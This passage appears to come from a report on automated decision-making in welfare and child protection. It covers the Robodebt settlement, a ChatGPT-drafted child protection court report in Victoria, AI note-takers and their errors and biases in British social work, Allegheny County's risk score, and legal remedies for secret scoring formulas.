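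The judge who approved the agreement, Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement) [2026] FCA 1029*, thought the case for misfeasance was especially strong from 2017 onwards, when the problems were already apparent. Including legal and administrative costs, the government will pay up to A$548.5 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 claimants registered and that the scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total. The government had expected the original package to save A$1.7 billion.

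People who repaid money towards an averaged debt can generally take A$1,750 without proving any further loss. Those who repaid nothing, or no more than their recalculated debt, can receive A$1,000 if they show that the demand harmed them. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a much larger payment, including up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. It still excludes people whose debts the department calculated only from income details they gave in reply to its letters.

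Beach expected the fixed payments to be complete by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028. *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* (AAP News) reported that the first payments should arrive before the end of 2026. Parliament passed a law in September 2026 to exempt the payments from tax and from income tests for benefits (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reported that the company that financed the appeal has gone to an appeal court over the A$35 million the judge awarded it from the compensation money.

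### The anti-corruption inquiry

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter of its report. They were Morrison and five public servants, according to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*. The NACC at first declined to investigate, saying in June 2024 that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, as The New Daily's *Anti-corruption watchdog won’t pursue robodebt referrals* (2024) reported. It opened an investigation in April 2025 and published its report on 11 March 2026 (NACC, 2026).

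The NACC found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared Morrison and the other three of corrupt conduct. This is consistent with the Royal Commission's criticism of Morrison, because a minister can fail to ask an obvious question without acting corruptly.

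The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Both made important admissions or statements during its investigation, but a criminal court could not use them, and the remaining evidence was not enough to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The NACC made no recommendations because the government had already carried out the Royal Commission's proposals on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

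## What happens when generative AI writes the case record?

Generative AI now writes some of the records that risk scores and benefit checks rely on. Social workers use it to turn rough notes into reports and recorded conversations into case notes, and many say it saves them hours a week. It can also put false or misleading statements into a family's file, where a judge or the next caseworker may take them for the social worker's own observations. It put such statements into a report to a court in the Australian state of Victoria.

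### A doll in a court report

Around September 2023, a child protection worker in Victoria, Australia, used ChatGPT to help draft a report about a young child. The parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. The Children's Court had already removed the child under interim orders and needed the report to decide on longer-term protection. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), published its findings in 2024 as *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker*.

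The report stated that the father had reportedly used a child's doll for sexual purposes. Later, it cited the same doll in the parents' favour, as one of the "age-appropriate toys" they had provided to help the child develop. It also described sexual violence only as "alleged misconduct".

Reports of this kind include a section on the family's strengths. The worker may have asked ChatGPT to fill in that section from notes that mentioned a toy. ChatGPT predicts likely text, so it could easily have responded with a sentence about suitable toys. This is a guess, because the department could not see what the worker had typed. OVIC thought the passage was so inappropriate that no child protection practitioner could reasonably have written it.

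The worker's team manager reviewed and approved the report, which then went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, one of the department's lawyers read it and noticed the odd language and the weak assessment of risk. The department withdrew the report, filed a new one, and told the people affected and OVIC. Neither the court nor the department changed any decision about the child as a result.

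One human review missed the problems before a later one caught them. The report's American spellings and nonsensical sentences gave the lawyer some help. Newer models write much more smoothly, so a reviewer today would have fewer such clues and would have to notice that the doll was in the wrong section.

The error also made the parents look safer than they were, and a court could have sent a child home because of it. By contrast, most complaints about software in child protection concern families it makes look dangerous.

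The worker also gave OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, details of the family's child protection case, which the department could then no longer control. The worker admitted using ChatGPT but denied entering personal details. OVIC concluded that the worker probably had entered them, including names. Names appeared throughout the passages that looked machine-written, and a worker trying to save time was unlikely to have removed each one and put it back afterwards. Colleagues also described a demonstration in which the worker typed in clients' names.

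### A hundred cases with signs of ChatGPT

The worker had also used ChatGPT for case notes, letters to clients and two court reports. Colleagues had known about it for three or four months, possibly longer. The department therefore reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of possible ChatGPT use in 100 of them. The documents included court reports, case plans and risk assessments.

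The figure of 100 is a count of suspected uses, and the true number could be higher or lower. Reviewers looked for signs such as unusually sophisticated language, American phrasing and overly positive descriptions of parents. They often could not tell whether a poor passage came from ChatGPT or from the unit's generally poor practice, and two reviewers sometimes disagreed. They would also have missed competent AI-written text. The department judged that none of the other documents distorted the risk to a child as badly as the first, and OVIC agreed after reading nine samples.

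One of these samples still shows how hard such text is to assess. It describes a family home in the style of a novel, with empty pizza boxes on the counters, overflowing trash cans and mildew creeping up the walls. Someone who reads the file later cannot tell whether the worker saw all this or typed something like "house dirty and cluttered" and ChatGPT supplied the rest. In the first case the passage is only badly written, but in the second the file contains fabricated evidence of neglect.

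Across the department, nearly 900 of roughly 7,000 employees visited ChatGPT on work devices between July and December 2023. The logs recorded only the visits, so many of these employees may have done nothing wrong. In April 2024 the department emailed them all to ask what they had used the site for. Ten replied, mentioning tasks such as translation and essay writing.

OVIC found that the department had seriously breached two of the state's privacy principles, which require organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it from misuse and unauthorised disclosure. When the worker drafted the report, the department had no rules about generative AI and did not block any AI tools, so staff had to work out for themselves whether they could use them. It had held sessions on the risks only for managers and leaders, and it issued its first specific guidance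 that October.

The department accepted both breaches but called the case an isolated incident. It also claimed that OVIC had not found staff using generative AI for sensitive work, and OVIC replied that it had. OVIC is clearly right about the court report, but it is harder to say how isolated the case was because the evidence on the other documents is weak.

In October 2024, state MP Georgie Crozier asked whether the department had identified every child protection document drafted with AI. The Parliament of Victoria's *Child protection* (2024) records the minister's reply that the department was carrying out OVIC's requirements. A firm yes would have been hard to justify because the department could not see what its staff had typed.

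### What followed the Victorian ban

In September 2024, OVIC ordered the department to stop child protection staff from using generative AI text tools. The department had to tell staff not to use them, block 15 named products (including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini), and keep looking for new ones to block. It also had to prevent staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software. The department could have asked OVIC to relax the blocks early if it had strong evidence that its other safeguards worked.

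The order required the blocks only until 5 November 2026 but set no end date for the instruction to staff. Two sets of OVIC guidance, both dated June 2026, also apply to Victorian public bodies in general.

The first, *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), covers products such as the free version of ChatGPT. It says staff should not enter personal information into these tools or use them for assessments or decisions that may have consequences for someone. A worker who repeated the 2023 episode would therefore still be going against OVIC's guidance and probably breaching the privacy principles. The department (DFFH) has a similar rule for the outside organisations it pays to provide services. Its *Funded organisations and data security* forbids them to put client information or case notes into public AI tools.

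The second, *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), covers secure products that an organisation buys and runs within its own systems. OVIC is more permissive about these tools, but says an organisation should assess the privacy risks of each use separately and may find that some units should not use them at all. It also calls for particular care when staff use AI to summarise facts or evidence that will influence a decision. This guidance could allow a child protection service to adopt a tool like Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the 2024 order required the department to block.

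A secure tool would have kept the family's details away from OpenAI, but it could have produced the same sentence about the doll. In its reply to OVIC, the department acknowledged that unchecked output from even a secure, approved tool poses a significant risk to accuracy.

OVIC illustrates the remaining risk with an invented case. A woman sends a regulator a 20-page complaint about a government department, describing serious harm and asking for A$20,000. An officer has an AI tool cut it to two pages and forwards only the summary, which leaves out crucial parts of her allegations and plays down the harm. The department decides that the matter was trivial and offers A$1,000. An officer who checked the summary only for false statements might have approved it.

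### From a conversation to a case note

In the Victorian case, a worker used a general chatbot without permission. British councils, by contrast, are buying AI note-takers and training staff to use them. Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British organisation that researches AI's effects on society, reports in *Scribe and prejudice?* (2026) that 85 local authorities were using one such product in 2025. Parker adds that social workers spend only about 20 percent of their week face to face with the people they support. The government has also built its own tool for councils, Minute, which Parker described in *Transcribing trust* (2025).

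Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services for Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, explained at a webinar how social workers use Magic Notes, an AI transcription tool. CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care, published the webinar transcript as *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* A social worker puts a phone on the table and records the visit. The software makes a word-for-word transcript and then fills in a template the worker has chosen, such as a case note or meeting minutes. The worker edits the draft and copies it into the council's case system.

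Suppose a mother tells a social worker, "My sister was scared I'd hurt myself, but I never would." Several things can go wrong before that sentence reaches the file.

The recording may be poor. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, said at the same webinar that results were worse when large families talked over one another and in noisy hospital wards. If a child shouts over the word "never", the tool may miss it and leave the denial out of the record.

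The transcription may be wrong even if the recording is clear. Bruff noted that these tools can perform worse for people with certain accents or speech impediments, or whose first language is not English. They can also fabricate speech. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Careless Whisper*, tested OpenAI's Whisper transcription system on thousands of short recordings, many of them from people with a language disorder. About 1 percent of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and this happened more often when speakers left longer silences. The tests, run in 2023, covered only one system and no social work conversations, so we can't use this figure to estimate the error rate of current note-taking tools. But parents presumably often leave long silences when describing something painful.

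The summary is a third source of error. A model might shorten the mother's sentence to "concerns about self-harm were discussed". This isn't false, but it omits who was concerned and what the mother answered. The template also affects what is kept. Morgan said the general meeting template keeps small talk about football and the weather, while the formal supervision template removes it. Bruff heard of a draft that recorded the weather or someone's pets when the worker needed it to describe how distressed a child was by the parents' arguments.

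Finally, the software may draft an assessment, which requires judging what the conversation meant. A heading for risks in the template may lead the model to write something under it, and "concerns about self-harm" could become "the mother is at risk of self-harm". Morgan's comparison of Magic Notes to a dictaphone with a typist attached suits a transcript quite well, but not an assessment, because a typist does not decide which parts of a family's life count as risks.

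Some workers dictate to the AI note-taker in the car after a visit instead of recording the family, often because the family did not want a device in the room. The note then depends on the worker's memory, as a handwritten one would, and the software has no record of what the family said.

Even with a recording, the evidence does not last long. Dumfries and Galloway has the supplier delete transcripts within 90 days, or sooner if staff request it. This protects the family's privacy, but a mother who first sees the case note a year later can no longer use the transcript to show what she said.

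### What social workers told researchers

The Ada Lovelace Institute published its study of these tools in February 2026. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a community interest company that advises on social care law, the researchers worked with 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. Bruff reports a total of 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools with adults or children. The researchers also interviewed managers who buy and evaluate the tools, and experts from industry and universities.

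Most of the social workers were enthusiastic. Some said the tools had halved the time they spent on documents, which could save several hours a week. Others saved two or three minutes now and then. A few could work close to normal hours for the first time in years. Neurodivergent staff, who may find the paperwork especially hard, also benefited.

Families also benefited. Social workers could look at the person in front of them instead of a laptop. One used the time she saved to message children and ask how school had gone, in addition to the contact the law required. These gains matter in a job that many people leave because of the paperwork.

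The same people described serious errors. One draft stated that a person had shown signs of suicidal thinking, although nobody had mentioned suicide in the conversation. Others contained misspelled names or the wrong person's name. One social worker called the way her tool referred to children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

Some later accounts make the suicide example sound worse than it was. CARE (2026), a Christian campaigning charity, writes that false warnings of suicidal thoughts have appeared in official records. But in the case Bruff described, the worker deleted the statement before the draft entered the council's system. Parker also presents such false reports as errors that social workers had caught.

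Staff varied widely in how carefully they checked their drafts. Some went through them line by line, and a few of these people saved no time. Others took about two minutes to look for glaring mistakes before pasting the text into the system. Councils and suppliers all told the researchers that a social worker must review the output, but they did not agree on what a proper review involves.

None of the interviewees thought that errors had got through in their own work, though some had seen what looked like AI errors in colleagues' records. Both could be true, but people are poor judges of how many mistakes they miss, since they only know about the ones they find. Automation bias would make them miss more mistakes without realising it.

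The study shows that fabrications occur and that some are serious. Because it relies on interviews, it cannot show whether fabrications affect one note in 20 or one in 2,000, or how many survive review. Bruff made the same point. The interviewees also had experience with the tools, so people who tried one and gave up may have reported different experiences.

The study also cannot show that AI-drafted notes are worse than ones social workers write themselves. Morgan admitted that his notes became shorter and less informative as he gained experience and had less time. Parker accepts that a carefully used tool may produce records at least as good as an overstretched social worker's. A tired worker's three-line note on an hour-long visit may contain nothing invented and still omit nearly everything the child said.

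### Trials that count hours

Dumfries and Galloway's trial began in the team that protects adults at risk, partly because the team had many vacancies. Morgan reported savings of up to nine hours a week on administrative work. The council then offered the tool to all its social work staff. It trained 1,100 people, but using the tool is voluntary and only about 300 do so regularly.

The nine-hour saving comes from one team with an unusually heavy workload, and Morgan did not describe a comparison group. The average saving across all staff is probably lower, because most trained staff do not use the tool regularly. After workers have used the tool for a year, the council plans to repeat an earlier study of how they spend their time. This should give a better estimate, especially if it also counts time spent checking.

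Councils in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study mostly evaluated the tools on efficiency. Some carried out thorough evaluations that involved people with experience of care, but many could not afford to. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people* quotes the institute as calling current approaches to ethics and evaluation "limited and light-touch". Councils buy the tools to relieve a shortage of staff and money, so they have a stronger reason to measure hours saved than to look for errors. Parker notes that councils lack detailed information on how the products compare on accuracy or bias.

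A council could measure accuracy fairly easily. With the family's permission, it could keep a sample of recordings for longer and have independent reviewers compare each one with three documents: the AI draft, the version the social worker approved, and a note written by hand by another worker. The reviewers would count fabrications, important omissions and statements attributed to the wrong person. The council would then know how often the software makes mistakes, how many of them staff catch, and whether the old method was better.

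How many errors staff catch matters as much as how many the software makes. To take invented figures, suppose a council produces 50,000 notes a year and one draft in 100 contains a serious fabrication. If staff catch nine out of ten, 50 false statements a year enter people's files. If hurried staff catch only half, 250 do. A council should therefore be careful about how it uses the time the software saves. Morgan said that some areas had seen the tools as a chance to give social workers more cases, which his council had decided against. A council that increases caseloads may lose the careful checking that made the tool acceptable.

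The public seems to care about checking too. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman, Salter and co-authors, 2026) reports on a survey experiment with 1,127 carers in England. Each read about an assessment of someone's care needs. In one version, the social worker took notes by hand. In another, an AI tool took the notes and the social worker checked the summary. The third version also used AI but did not mention any check.

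Jed Meers, one of the researchers, described the results at the CELCIS webinar. Ratings fell sharply on almost every measure of fairness when there was no check. When there was a check, the AI version scored higher than handwritten notes on transparency and on whether the person could give enough information for a fair decision. It scored lower on privacy and on whether the social worker treated the person as a human being and not just a case.

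The carers were reading about an imaginary assessment, whereas parents under investigation may lose a child, so these results are weak evidence of how those parents would react. Morgan has met little opposition from families. Those who refuse are usually parents or carers, and he suspects that children go along with the recording because they have less power. His council asks permission to use the tool on home visits, but for formal meetings, such as those that plan a child's care, it only tells people that it is using it. Other social workers told the Ada Lovelace Institute about children who disliked being recorded because it reminded them of police interviews.

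### Bias that one reader cannot see

A social worker who was at the meeting can spot a false mention of suicide in an AI summary, but a slight, consistent difference in how a model describes men and women is much harder to notice because each summary may look reasonable by itself.

In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Sam Rickman (2025) of the London School of Economics tested whether language models summarise care records differently for men and women. Rickman took the care records of 617 older people from a London council and made a second version of each, changing only the person's gender. Several language models then summarised both versions, so any consistent difference between a model's two sets of summaries had to come from its response to gender.

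The results depended on the model. Google's Gemma played down women's needs more often than men's, and its summaries of men focused more on physical and mental health problems and used more direct language. Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any of the measures. Someone who relies on Gemma's summaries to decide how much care people get could therefore see a man and a woman with identical needs differently.

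This is strong evidence that the choice of model can matter, but it doesn't show that any council's note-taker is biased. Rickman tested models from 2024 on written records of older adults, while a commercial product adds its own instructions and templates and may use a different model. The study also did not track what care anyone received. Its most useful contribution may be its method, which a council could apply to any product before buying it. The method could also test whether a tool describes a mother and a father differently when they have behaved the same way.

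In *Examining Risks of Racial Biases in NLP Tools for Child Protective Services*, Field, Coston and colleagues (2023) tested several kinds of software that read caseworkers' notes. They found little evidence that using the notes to predict risk made racial bias worse. They found more consistent racial differences in tools that pick out people's names, although that task seems much less sensitive.

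If an agency uses software to search a long file for relatives who might take in a child, and the software misses a grandmother, the child may go to strangers instead. The tools in question were older and simpler than today's generative models, which may well find names more reliably. But an agency that tests only its risk model for bias could miss a problem in the software that prepares the file.

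When a tool does show bias of this kind, the social worker who signs the note is in a poor position to correct it. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute's finding that social workers "assume full responsibility for AI transcription tools". This is reasonable for the facts of a conversation they took part in, but much less reasonable for a pattern that only appears across hundreds of summaries. The supplier or the council could test for such a pattern, but an individual worker could not.

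### Rules for staff

British social workers get inconsistent instructions about when they may use AI transcription tools. Bruff said that some councils ban the tools from statutory work, the formal processes that the law requires, while others encourage staff to use them wherever possible. Some police forces do not allow them in joint meetings with social workers and children because they doubt the tools' accuracy. In health care, the medicines regulator treats them as medical devices, and there is guidance on which ones staff may use. A social worker who attends meetings with both services has to work out which rules apply.

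Scotland's code of conduct for social service workers requires accurate records, whoever or whatever drafts them. Morgan's council applies this by requiring staff to edit and take ownership of every AI-written note. First-line managers also check that records are specific to the child and do not sound machine-written. The check for specificity is more useful, because a record that sounds natural can still be false, and removing the signs of AI makes it harder for a court to know to ask how the worker produced the record.

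The Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators and councils to agree on common guidance for statutory work. It also wants decision-makers to be able to tell more easily when AI helped to write a record, and suggests that councils list their tools on a public government register. A register would show a judge that a council uses an AI note-taker, but the judge would need a label on the document itself to know whether AI drafted it.

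The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC) treats text that an AI tool generates about a person as newly collected personal information, so the organisation must take reasonable steps to ensure the text is accurate, as it would with information from an interview. OVIC also warns that an organisation cannot excuse a privacy breach by blaming the AI. This puts some of the responsibility on the employer, which chooses the tool and decides how much time staff have to check its output.

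### How one false sentence spreads

Suppose an AI-drafted case note falsely records that a mother has had suicidal thoughts, and the social worker checking it misses the error. Three months later, another worker takes over the case, reads the file before meeting her, and writes an assessment that mentions "a history of suicidal ideation". A lawyer preparing for court copies the phrase into an application. The claim now appears in three documents, and a judge could easily take this for corroboration, although it comes from the same false sentence each time.

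The claim also becomes harder to check as it passes from one worker to the next. The first worker was in the room and could have caught the mistake from memory. The second worker wasn't there, and the supplier may have deleted the transcript by then. If the mother denies ever having had such thoughts, staff may take her denial as a sign that she is hiding something.

Agencies were copying mistakes from one file to another long before generative AI. AI could make this more common by producing longer records that staff did not write, and by making it easier to reuse old ones. In a hypothetical example from OVIC, an officer asks a tool to base a rejection letter on an earlier one. The letter goes to the right applicant but contains details of someone else's case, so the applicant reasonably wonders whose circumstances the officer considered.

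Some councils are considering software that would automatically transfer AI-written notes into the case system. Morgan said he would refuse to use a note-taker that could do this, because copying the text by hand forces someone to take responsibility for it. Copying by hand is a modest safeguard, since a hurried worker can do it without reading the note closely, but automatic transfer would remove it.

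The false sentence could reach a predictive risk model in several ways. Many models use only coded data, such as dates, diagnoses and numbers of referrals, so the sentence would not affect them directly. But a worker who believes it might tick a box for parental mental illness, and New York City's model for choosing which investigations to review has used information about a caretaker's mental health. The sentence might also lead a worried professional to make a new referral, and models like Allegheny County's count referrals. A model that uses the text of case notes, as some of those tested in England did, could pick up the sentence directly.

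If the mother's children later go into care partly because of the false history, a model retrained on that removal will learn to rate families with records like hers as high-risk.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews did not follow errors this far, and Bruff said it was unclear what AI mistakes in care records mean for the decisions that rely on them, including court decisions. The evidence therefore does not show how often a fabricated sentence has affected a judgment or a risk score. An agency could make such errors easier to trace by marking which parts of a note AI drafted and recording the source of each claim in later documents. The lawyer in the example would then see that "a history of suicidal ideation" came from an AI-drafted note of a single visit, and could ask the mother about it before the hearing.

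## Can a family see, challenge or correct what a system says about it?

Families can usually contest a child's removal, and claimants can usually contest a debt, but few people can contest the automated output that came before the decision. Most parents with a risk score never learn they have one. The table covers the five elements of contesting an output for the best-documented example of each kind: Allegheny County's score, the Dutch tax administration's fraud flag, Australia's averaged debt, and the notes that AI tools draft for British councils.

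| Element | Risk score | Fraud flag | Automated debt | AI-written note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | No. Only screening staff see it. | No. Parents heard about the check, not the flag. | Partly. The department sent a letter, often to an old address. | Partly. Families may know about the recording, but the note may carry no AI label. |
| Reasons | No. The family gets no explanation. | No. Even the official did not know them. | No. The letters did not explain averaging. | Partly. A parent can read the text but cannot tell which words the tool supplied. |
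| Evidence | No. Parents cannot see which records the tool combined. | No. Parents got files with passages blacked out. | Partly. People saw the income figure but had to find their own payslips. | Briefly. One council's supplier deletes transcripts within 90 days. |
| Independent reviewer | Not for the score. A court may review a later removal. | Not for the flag. Courts reviewed the debt. | Yes, a tribunal. | Not for the draft. A court may test the note if the case gets that far. |
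| Correction | Only if someone corrects or erases the record behind it. | Rarely. For years, judges upheld full recovery. | Only for the person who won. | Uncertain. Copies may survive in later documents. |

Of these systems' outputs, an automated debt is the easiest for a family to see, challenge or correct, but Robodebt showed that winning an appeal does little for anyone else if the agency treats each defeat as an exception.

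A mother can dispute a case note that misreports her because she remembers what she said. A score is harder to dispute. She could object that a record behind it is false, that a true record (such as an old jail stay) should not count against her, or that the model is unfair to people like her. Correcting the database would resolve only the first objection.

### The Hackneys and the score they could not see

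Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who live near Pittsburgh, both have intellectual disabilities. In October 2021 they took their seven-month-old daughter to hospital because she was refusing her bottle, and doctors diagnosed dehydration and malnutrition. On 10 November the county received a referral from the state's hotline. According to the referral, the parents and an aunt had intellectual disabilities and did not seem to understand that the girl needed to eat more often (Ward, 2024, *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby*). A caseworker visited on 15 November, and three days later the county took the baby into foster care.

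The Hackneys wondered whether the Allegheny tool had singled them out because of their disabilities. Youth Today reported in *Here’s how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities* that the county refused to disclose any score, and that neither the county nor the developers explained which variables might have counted against them. The family's lawyer, Robin Frank, could have read the county's published methods and asked for the model's weights, but could not find out whether the Hackneys had a score, what it was, which records produced it or who had seen it.

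The score may not have mattered, because the county has to investigate the most serious referrals regardless of score. The published accounts do not show whether this referral was in that group, but a report of a malnourished baby might well have been.

Frank told the ABA Journal that a caseworker had said to the Hackneys, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk" (*Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*). The county's rules don't allow caseworkers to see the score. This caseworker may have seen it anyway or meant some other assessment, or the Hackneys may have misunderstood. The county could probably have settled this by checking its own system, but declined to discuss the case.

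The family did identify a human error. When the caseworker asked Andrew how often he fed the baby, he said twice a day, counting only his own feeds. His wife, mother and sister also fed her, and the total was six to nine feeds a day, according to the couple's later lawsuit. The caseworker wrote down two or three. The county's application for emergency custody then stated that no adult in the home had recognised that the baby was not getting enough food. According to Frank, the girl was diagnosed in February 2023 with a disorder that can disrupt the sense of taste, and she was still struggling to eat in foster care.

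### The complaints to the Justice Department

In autumn 2022, civil rights lawyers at the US Justice Department began asking about the tool and urged people to file formal complaints. Frank filed one for the Hackneys that October. She also filed or helped file complaints for two other families in the county, involving mental health conditions and recovery from addiction.

The complaints relied on the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), which bars state and local governments from discriminating on the basis of disability. Robyn Powell, a law professor who studies the rights of disabled parents, argues that the ban covers screening tools that pick out disabled people. Allegheny's tool has at times used diagnoses of mental disorders and payments of Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit whose recipients include disabled people.

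The county replied that such data predict removals and that disabled parents may need extra support (Ho and Burke, 2023, *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare could have the potential for discrimination*). Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, said she knew of no risk assessment in child welfare, computerised or manual, that ignored parents' mental health and drug use. That is a fair answer to the claim that the problem began with software, but it does not settle whether the practice is lawful. If caseworkers remove children from disabled parents more readily, disability will predict removal even if those parents are no more dangerous. Traci LaLiberte, who researches disability and child welfare at the University of Minnesota, says there is no evidence that disabled parents harm their children at higher rates.

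Frank said the department opened a formal investigation in February 2023. The department would not comment, and it does not appear to have published any finding.

Even a finding against the county might not have brought the Hackneys' daughter home. Pennsylvania is among the states whose courts do not accept a breach of the ADA as a defence when the state ends a parent's rights, according to the National Federation of the Blind's *Disability Rights & the Family Regulation System* (2026). A complaint about the tool could change how the county scores other families, but a family court would still decide this child's case.

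In January 2024, a family court judge allowed the county to seek a permanent placement with the foster parents. The Hackneys sued the county on 29 February, alleging disability discrimination, misleading testimony and suppressed evidence. WPXI's *Couple files lawsuit, alleges CYF took their daughter* reported that the foster parents had adopted the girl, but the adoption was probably not final, because Ward reported a week after the filing that a permanent custody hearing was still to come in May. Neither account of the lawsuit mentions the screening tool. The couple sued over what they had been able to see: what caseworkers wrote, what they told the court and which services they failed to arrange.

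### Why agencies keep scores from families

Allegheny County's main argument is that a score only leads to an investigation. An investigator then gathers new evidence, and if the county wants to remove the child, the parents' lawyer can challenge that evidence in court. The judge never sees the score. The county told the Associated Press in 2017 that it withheld scores from investigators to avoid biasing them.

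There is good reason to be cautious about disclosing scores. If a score of 20 goes into the family's file, the investigator and the judge may read it too, and the judge may give it too much weight. The parents may also mistake a 20 for near-certainty when it is only a rank.

Allegheny County DHS also cites stigma as a reason to restrict who can see scores. It accepts that any system will wrongly flag some families, but expects the tool to do so less often than unaided staff, and says that restricting access limits the harm. This supports keeping scores from schools, landlords and caseworkers, but it is a weak reason for keeping them from the parents, whom the county wants to protect from stigma.

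A more serious difficulty is other people's privacy. The score draws on the records of everyone connected with the referral. An honest explanation to a mother might reveal her brother-in-law's time in jail or her own mother's treatment for addiction. It might also help her work out who reported her, although federal law requires agencies to protect that person's identity. An agency could show each adult only their own records, but then nobody in the family would have the whole explanation.

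Critics reply that an investigation is a burden in itself. A legal complaint by the ACLU of Pennsylvania (2020) described "highly intrusive, humiliating and coercive" investigations of new mothers in Allegheny County. One mother had a single unconfirmed positive test for marijuana, which the hospital ran without her consent. Her baby was healthy and tested negative. These are allegations, and that part of the complaint blames the hospital and the county, not the tool. But if they are accurate, a later hearing could not undo the investigation. Most investigated families never get a hearing, because their cases don't reach court.

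In Northampton County and Los Angeles, a score also influences what happens after screening, so the claim that it only opens an inquiry is plainly wrong there. The claim is much more accurate for Allegheny, if staff follow the county's written rules.

In Allegheny County, staff can question a score but parents cannot, even though parents know their own history better than any screener. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018) describes a planned button for reporting a score that seems wrong or surprising, with the research team reviewing each case anonymously. The county had added the button by 2019. In an early survey, nearly three-quarters of screeners said they occasionally came across a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said they often did, though some of these scores were presumably right.

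### Larimer County's plan to share

In 2022, Larimer County, Colorado, was testing a tool modelled on Allegheny County's and planned to show families their scores if it adopted the tool. Thad Paul, a manager there, thought it unethical not to share the scores. "It's their life and their history," he said. *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* (Ho and Burke, 2022) contrasts this plan with Allegheny County and Oregon, which both withheld scores.

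A year later, Youth Today reported that Larimer County did not know which variables its tool used. A spokeswoman explained that the variables and weights were part of the developers' code. A Larimer family would therefore have received notice but no explanation. In Allegheny, anyone can read the list of variables, but a parent cannot learn how those variables applied to their own child.

To find a mistake in a score, a family needs to know which of its own records raised it. Suppose a county told a father that his son had scored 18, mainly because of four referrals in the past year and a jail booking. He could reply that two of the referrals were one phone call entered twice, and that the booking belonged to another man with his name. He couldn't spot either error if he knew only the score, or only that the model counts referrals and bookings.

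Other agencies do not seem to have adopted plans like Larimer's. In late 2023, Anjana Samant of the ACLU said the organisation knew of no agency that told investigated parents or their lawyers the score.

### Secret formulas in American courts

The US Constitution requires "due process" when the state takes away someone's liberty or property, and federal courts have applied this requirement in two cases to formulas that outsiders could not check.

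In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, disabled adults in Idaho challenged the formula that the state used to set their budgets for care at home. Many of their budgets had fallen sharply. The state would not explain why, and at first it treated the formula as a trade secret. After the lawsuit forced the state to disclose the formula, the plaintiffs' experts found that it was based on a small and unreliable set of records. In 2016, the judge held that the budgets were arbitrary and that participants had no fair way to challenge them. The plaintiffs eventually won an order requiring the state to replace the formula.

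The Houston case concerned teachers whose school district could dismiss them over scores calculated by SAS, the company behind Los Angeles County's abandoned AURA model. SAS kept its method secret, so teachers could not check their scores. The district also conceded that it could not correct one teacher's score alone, because a new calculation would change everyone else's. In 2017, the judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial. He did not order SAS to publish its method, reasoning that if the district could not use secret scores fairly, it should stop basing dismissals on them. In the settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

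These cases apply easily to an automated debt, which takes people's money, but mostly not to an advisory risk score. The Idaho plaintiffs lost care and the Houston teachers could lose their jobs, but a family loses nothing merely because a hotline screener is given a score. The investigation that may follow does not usually count as a loss either. In *Watterson v. Page* (1993), a federal appeals court held that parents have no constitutional right to be free from child abuse investigations. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court held that damage to reputation alone does not trigger due process. A parent's rights become strong when the agency tries to remove the child, but by then the agency relies on evidence other than the score.

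### What European law gives a person

In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague struck down the law behind SyRI, a Dutch government system that linked records on work, benefits, tax, debts and housing to flag people who might be committing fraud. The court found that the law breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had not disclosed the risk model, so the court could not check it, and nobody had to tell people that the system had flagged them. The government argued that a flag had no legal consequence until an official investigated. The court accepted that a flag was not itself a legal decision, but found that it still had a significant effect on a person's private life.

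That reasoning covers advisory scores better than any other rule discussed here, but it has practical limits. The judgment binds only the Dutch government. Campaign groups brought the case, against a whole law, because people who don't know that a system flagged them can hardly sue.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An agency does not necessarily avoid this rule by having an official sign each decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that supplied scores to banks, which then decided whether to lend. The court held that producing a score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The evidence was that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case.

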